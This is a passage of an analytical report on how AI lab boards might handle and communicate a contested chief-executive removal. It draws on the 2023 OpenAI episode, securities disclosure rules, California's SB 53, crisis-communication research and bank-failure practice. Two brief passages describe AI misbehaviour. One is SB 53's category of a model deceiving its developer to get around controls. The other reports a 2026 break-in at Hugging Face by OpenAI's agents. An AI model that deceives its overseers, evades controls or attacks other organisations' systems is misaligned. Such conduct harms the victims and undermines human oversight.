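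These commitments help an employee who has noticed a danger or a broken rule, but they do little for 700 employees who want to know why their chief executive has gone and whether their shares are still worth anything.

Companies rarely publish the name of an emergency successor, because doing so would invite rivalry and speculation. But a lab could say that it has chosen one, when the directors last reviewed the choice, and how soon after a dismissal the staff would hear from that person. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have a policy on emergency succession. Nasdaq, where Nvidia trades, has no equivalent rule. Nvidia had an interim chief executive ready on the day Huang resigned, but had to hire a search firm to look for a permanent one.

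### The legal minimum

US listed companies report major events to the SEC on Form 8-K, and Item 5.02 covers departures of directors and top executives. The requirement has long applied to Nvidia, and to Anthropic since it went public on 19 November 2026. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide from WilmerHale, the law firm that had reviewed Altman's firing, gives the usual deadline as four business days after the event. A Friday event must therefore normally be reported by the following Thursday. Altman was fired on a Friday in 2023, but the following Thursday was Thanksgiving, so a listed OpenAI would have had until 24 November to report his dismissal, three days after it announced his return.

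The duty to report can arise before anyone has left. According to SEC staff, a director's notice of a decision to resign triggers it even if the notice is oral or conditional, but merely discussing resignation does not. The staff also suggest, in answers reproduced by PwC, that boards have directors give such notice to the corporate secretary, so that the company knows when it has received one. OpenAI's directors had probably said they would resign if they could accept their replacements. At a listed company, lawyers would have had to decide whether that was a conditional resignation or just bargaining.

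The form requires a company to disclose that its chief executive has left and when, but not why. A listed company can therefore lawfully say less about firing its chief executive than OpenAI's board did. Nvidia's directors, for example, thanked Huang without mentioning the allegations. However, if a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company has to describe the disagreement.

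The requirements may also narrow. Item 5.02 covers certain jobs by title and the company's "named executive officers," currently about five people, selected partly by pay. On 13 November 2026, the day after Huang resigned, the SEC (2026) proposed reducing that group to the chief executive and the finance chief in most cases. If the SEC adopts the change and the new definition carries over to Form 8-K, a lab might no longer have to report the exit of a highly paid chief scientist.

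Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") limits whom a listed company can tell first. A company that intentionally gives important non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must tell the public at the same time, according to eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* (the government's online text as of July 2026). It may tell people earlier if they expressly agree to keep the information confidential or already owe the company a duty of trust, as its lawyers do. After an accidental disclosure, the company has 24 hours or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later, to tell the public (eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*).

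Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to reporters or employees. If a director or employee leaks information in breach of a duty to the company, the rule does not treat the leak as the company's disclosure, so it does not require the company to respond. Regulation FD would therefore have done little about the anonymous briefings of November 2023, even if OpenAI had been a listed company.

### What California's law covers

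The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, also requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

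The law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stolen counts if someone is killed or injured as a result. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A fall in share prices would not count, however large, because it is not property damage under the law.

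State officials quoted by Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet this definition. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

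Even if more incidents qualified, the reports would be of little use to employees trying to check a safety rumor over a weekend. Developers and members of the public file them confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the state will produce an annual report that combines the incidents and omits names.

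SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns about a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues with power to act. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This burden matters when a company may have had more than one motive for a dismissal, as OpenAI may have had in October 2026.

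The law does not include METR or other outside evaluators among the people a covered employee may report to, so it might not have helped Korbak even if everything he told METR was true. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

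New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends these laws as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also supports California's approach but thinks the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity and how they respond to incidents. A contested change of leadership is not among them, so labs have to plan for that themselves.

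### A successor who has read the evidence

Most importantly, before the vote, the directors should show the proposed interim chief executive their evidence and ask whether she will take the job and defend the decision under her own name. OpenAI's board told Murati the night before the announcement, apparently without securing such a promise, and by Sunday she was trying to rehire Altman.

Asking is risky because she may warn the chief executive. Suppose a board thinks its decision has a 20 percent chance of surviving if it doesn't ask, and an 80 percent chance of collapsing in public. If it asks, there is a 25 percent chance that she warns him and he stops the vote. Otherwise she is equally likely to agree or refuse. If she refuses, the board drops the plan quietly. If she agrees, the decision survives 60 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that the decision survives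 is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 22.5 percent,

and the chance of a public collapse is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 15 percent.

Asking barely improves the board's chance of success, but it makes a public collapse much less likely. If the board lacks support, it finds out while it can still do something else, such as commission an outside review of the chief executive's conduct. Asking would make success less likely if the chance of a warning were above one third, and OpenAI's directors may have thought it was. Even then, they would have had to weigh a small gain from secrecy against the much greater risk to the company.

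The board's first-choice replacement should agree in writing to a short list of reasons for the leadership change, and so should a second candidate. The directors should also ask everyone who supplied evidence for permission to name them as a source. If someone refuses, the directors need to know whether their case is strong enough without that person.

### The first statement

Public-health agencies have had to learn how to communicate before they know much. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trains officials in crisis and emergency risk communication, which has six principles. The first two are "be first" and "be right." *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, a summary by the European project ASSET, explains that people often come to prefer the first source they hear. Being right includes saying what officials don't know and how they are trying to find out.

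OpenAI's board spoke first on Friday but lost that advantage when Brockman posted a more detailed account that night and the directors had nothing to add.

The CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* warns officials not to over-reassure, which rules out words like "seamless." It tells them to acknowledge uncertainty and the distress it causes, and to explain that there is a process for learning more. It also recommends "anticipatory guidance," or telling people what is likely to happen next. Murati could have told employees on Friday that some colleagues would probably resign that night and that newspapers might report talks about Altman's return. Those events would then have looked less like proof that the board had lost control.

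A holding statement on these lines might have read:

> The board has removed Sam Altman as chief executive because it can no longer rely on what he tells it. Mira Murati has read the board's evidence, supports the decision and is now interim chief executive. Neither financial misconduct nor a safety emergency led to this decision. Your jobs, pay and visas are unaffected. We do not yet know whether the planned share sale will go ahead. Ms. Murati and two directors will take employees' questions at 3 p.m., and we will publish an update at 6 p.m.

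The statement's charge against Altman is no harsher than the one the board published, so it adds little legal risk. As a public figure, he would have had to prove that the directors knew the charge was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The statement also addresses employees' practical worries, which the real announcement did not.

Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust less than officials often fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. When a report gave a range around a figure, people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. The experiments used ordinary news statistics, not statements about readers' own jobs, so the results are encouraging but may not hold for a lab in crisis.

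The CDC's record shows that a good manual isn't enough. In 2022 its director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that the agency had not reliably met expectations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its confusing public guidance was one of the main complaints.

### What bank regulators do over a weekend

The FDIC usually closes a failing bank on a Friday after business hours and reopens it on Monday, often under another bank's name. Its announcement that evening gives much less space to the reasons for the failure than to practical information. It tells customers who now holds their deposits, that their checks will clear and their cards will work, that they must keep paying their loans, and which number to call.

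A lab should copy the practical announcement, but a lab without a committed successor gains very little by acting on a Friday. Friday suits a bank regulator because customers can withdraw little over a weekend, and because the regulator has often found a buyer before it closes the bank. OpenAI's employees could phone, post and negotiate all weekend, and the board had no equivalent of a buyer.

The plan should have the lab wait until the stock market closes before announcing a leadership change. According to Brockman's timeline, OpenAI published its announcement roughly half an hour before trading ended in New York, and Microsoft's shareholders had to react at once. Waiting until just after 1 p.m. in San Francisco, when the market closed, would have had almost no downside for the board.

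The evidence that bank regulators' methods work comes mainly from insured depositors, who generally leave their money in the bank. They have good reason to trust the FDIC, because no depositor has lost insured money since it was founded in 1933. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, however, the FDIC could tell uninsured customers only that they would receive part of their money within a week, not how much. The government's promise that Sunday to cover every deposit probably reassured them more than better wording on Friday could have. A lab's leaders should therefore find out before the announcement what they can guarantee, such as pay, vesting and access to computing power, and get partners to confirm in writing any guarantees that depend on them.

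### Who hears first, and when they hear more

The interim chief executive should hear the news days before the public announcement, the main partner and a few senior managers about an hour before, and the staff a few minutes before. Murati's call to Nadella came too late for Microsoft to prepare or for the board to learn anything from Microsoft's reaction.

Each early call increases the risk of a leak. At a listed company, a partner that owns shares should expressly agree to confidentiality before hearing the news, which satisfies Regulation FD. If the news leaks anyway, the company should publish the holding statement at once. After reports that they might remove Huang, Nvidia's directors waited a night to make their announcement, and investors sold shares during that time.

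After the first statement, the company should publish updates at fixed times, perhaps 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., even when it has nothing new. An employee who reads a rumor at 4 p.m. that the board has agreed to resign can then wait two hours to find out whether it is true. Fixed times also make silence less alarming, because nobody expects news between updates. OpenAI's directors set no such times, so people could read meaning into every hour of silence.

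Employees also need a meeting with people who know the answers. On Friday afternoon Sutskever had to defend the decision to upset colleagues without giving an example. The interim chief executive and at least two directors should attend, and employees should be able to submit questions anonymously. The speakers should answer each question, say when they expect to know the answer, or say that they can't share it and explain why. If they give the last reply to every important question, as the directors apparently did with OpenAI's executives, the meeting will make things worse.

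California law generally protects statements made without malice to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, such as an employer's explanation to its staff. A staff meeting is therefore legally safer than a post on the website, though someone will probably leak a recording.

### Keeping track of rumors

One person should keep a list of the claims that employees, reporters and partners are repeating. For each claim, the list should record when it first appeared, whether the company knows it to be true or false, and who is checking it. The company should correct a claim when people are acting on it and the company has evidence against it, without waiting for the next update if the claim concerns jobs or safety. When the company finds that it has made a mistake, it should say so in the same place and mark the change.

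Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky (2017) found that retractions worked better when they reminded readers of the false claim, although some communications advisers prefer not to repeat it in case people remember only the claim.

Corrections also work better if they offer another explanation. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did this far less often when the reports also gave evidence of arson. Lightcap's memo resembled the correction without the arson evidence, because the one reason he didn't rule out was too weak for most people to accept.

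If a lab denies five rumors and declines to comment on a sixth, many people will conclude that the sixth is true. The lab should therefore decide in advance which subjects it will never discuss, such as employees' health or a government investigation, and tell the public at the start of a crisis.

### An investigator whose findings the public can read

The board should name an outside investigator within a day, give a deadline and commit in advance to publishing the findings. Shear's promise of a full report within 30 days met the first two conditions, but the WilmerHale review that followed took longer, and OpenAI published only a summary.

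A useful report would list each allegation and whether the evidence supports it. The company might have to remove names or technical secrets. If so, it could follow the rule in SB 53, which requires a developer that redacts a safety document to describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the full version for five years.

Neither the chief executive nor the directors who voted to remove him should choose the investigator. A lab could agree on two or three acceptable firms while relations are good, excluding any that have worked for either side. Publishing the findings can weaken the confidentiality of the lawyers' work and give material to anyone suing the company. A board may decide not to publish for these reasons, but it should not then describe the review as independent proof that it was right.

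### A pause that nobody is forced to accept

The last part of the plan is a pause of a week or two, during which employees put off resigning and the lab's partners keep any job offers open. The pause addresses the fear of being left behind, which Microsoft's offer made worse.

In the earlier example of a run on a lab, a researcher valued her job at 10 if the lab survived, and she left for an offer worth 8 once she put the chance of collapse, *q*, above 25 percent. Now suppose the other company guarantees that the same offer will still be open after a collapse. Waiting is worth

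10(1 − *q*) + 8*q* = 10 − 2*q*,

which is at least 8 whatever *q* is. She has no reason to hurry, and neither do her colleagues.

The plan should include a guarantee that job offers made to staff during a leadership dispute will stay open. The safest version is a term in the lab's contract with its main partner that keeps any offer the partner makes during a dispute open for at least two weeks, though lawyers would still have to check it. The guarantee doesn't require employees to promise anything, which matters because a California company can't stop staff from resigning or working for a competitor. Rival labs also can't agree to stop hiring from one another. The Justice Department sued several technology companies over such agreements in 2010, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims.

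The pause gives the board time but no more bargaining power. Employees could still credibly threaten to leave together, but they would have less reason to do so before hearing the board's case.

### The OpenAI weekend under the plan

The table replays the first 72 hours in Pacific time. It assumes Murati agreed to defend the decision, which is the most favorable case for the board.

| Time | What happened in 2023 | What the plan requires | Main cost |
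|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday night | The board tells Murati she will be interim chief executive | Murati, who has had several days with the evidence, signs the reasons | She could have warned Altman |
| Friday, noon | The board fires Altman, and its post follows within about half an hour | Murati and a director call Nadella, who agrees to confidentiality | Microsoft has an hour to object |
| Friday, 12:45 p.m. | Employees are reading the post | The directors tell Altman and give him the statement | He starts calling supporters |
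| Friday, 1:05 p.m. | Theories spread on X | Employees get the holding statement, and the public gets it five minutes later | Altman may threaten to sue |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | At a meeting that afternoon, Sutskever denies that there has been a coup | Murati and two directors describe documented incidents and take questions | A recording leaks, and Altman disputes the incidents |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Brockman and several researchers resign that evening | The first update names the investigator and covers the share sale | The news about the sale may be bad |
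| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Lightcap's memo rules out most explanations | The board corrects the main rumors and repeats its own reason | People suspect whatever it leaves out |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | The press reports that the board agreed "in principle" to resign | The board publishes its position on any talks | It has less room to bargain |
| Sunday, noon | Executives press the board to bring Altman back | A second staff meeting; Microsoft confirms computing power and open offers | Microsoft may want something in return |
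| Sunday, 6 p.m. | The board prepares to replace Murati with Shear | Murati stays, and the update gives the investigator's timetable | Angry colleagues blame her |
| Monday, noon | Most of the staff have signed the letter | An outside firm runs a secret ballot on the board, Altman and leaving | The board may lose the vote |

Brockman would almost certainly still have resigned on Friday, and Pachocki probably would have too. They knew Altman well and acted before anyone could see what the rest of the staff would do. The plan would have made more difference to employees who knew little about the dispute. By Friday evening they would have heard specific allegations from an executive they trusted and known what was happening to their pay.

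This would have been very hard on the people involved. Murati would have had to accuse her boss in front of several hundred people who liked him, and Sutskever would have lost colleagues he had worked with for years. Altman would have heard detailed accusations against him before an investigator had tested them. The directors should therefore have given him a chance to respond in writing and, if he wished, published his response alongside their own account. That would have strengthened his campaign, but it would also have been fairer, and employees would have had both accounts in one place.

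The ballot could easily have gone against the board. In that case the directors would have learned on Monday roughly what they learned from the staff letter, but they would have understood better whether employees wanted Altman, feared a collapse or objected to the directors. They might then have offered to resign in favor of an independent board that would decide Altman's future after the investigation.

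In the less favorable case, Murati would have refused to defend the firing. She probably would have, since she later played down her complaints as management matters. The board would then have had to call it off on Thursday. Altman would have stayed, at least for a while, and the directors might have lost their majority before they could try again. But they lost it within a week anyway, and stopping would have spared OpenAI the other damage.

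### Objections

Information can change who holds power when that power depends on what people believe others will do. Altman, for example, depended on employees, investors and Microsoft to act on his behalf. But communication clearly couldn't replace power at Automattic, where Mullenweg controlled most of the votes, and at Nvidia the president of the United States wanted Huang back. A board should work out before the vote who could overrule it. If a controlling shareholder could, the board needs that shareholder's agreement or a lawyer more than a communication plan.

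A more worrying objection is that a company could use such a plan to silence critics. Managers could turn the rumor list into a record of who said what, treat a voluntary pause as a test of loyalty, or cite the notification order to justify punishing someone for talking to an evaluator. OpenAI employees have reason to worry about this because of the company's old exit agreements and the dismissals of October 2026. The list should therefore record claims without names, and an outside firm should collect the anonymous questions. The plan should also state that it does not limit reports to regulators, which federal and California law already protect in many cases. Labs could go further than SB 53 by naming the outside evaluators that staff may talk to and setting written rules about what they may share. Such rules would have left Korbak and OpenAI with much less to dispute.

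Bad managers could still ignore the plan. Publishing it before a crisis would help, because employees could then point to a broken promise instead of a general feeling of mistreatment.

Speed also leads to mistakes, and a mistake in the first hour can destroy the credibility that the plan depends on. SB 53 adds a legal risk, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An executive should therefore check the facts before announcing on the first morning that a dispute has nothing to do with safety. The fixed timetable gives some protection, because it lets the company say within minutes who is in charge and when the next update will come, both of which it controls, while leaving the disputed incidents to the documents and the investigator.

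But a lab can delay its statements for only so long. OpenAI's directors made almost no factual errors that weekend because they stated hardly any facts, and employees made their decisions with little information from the board.
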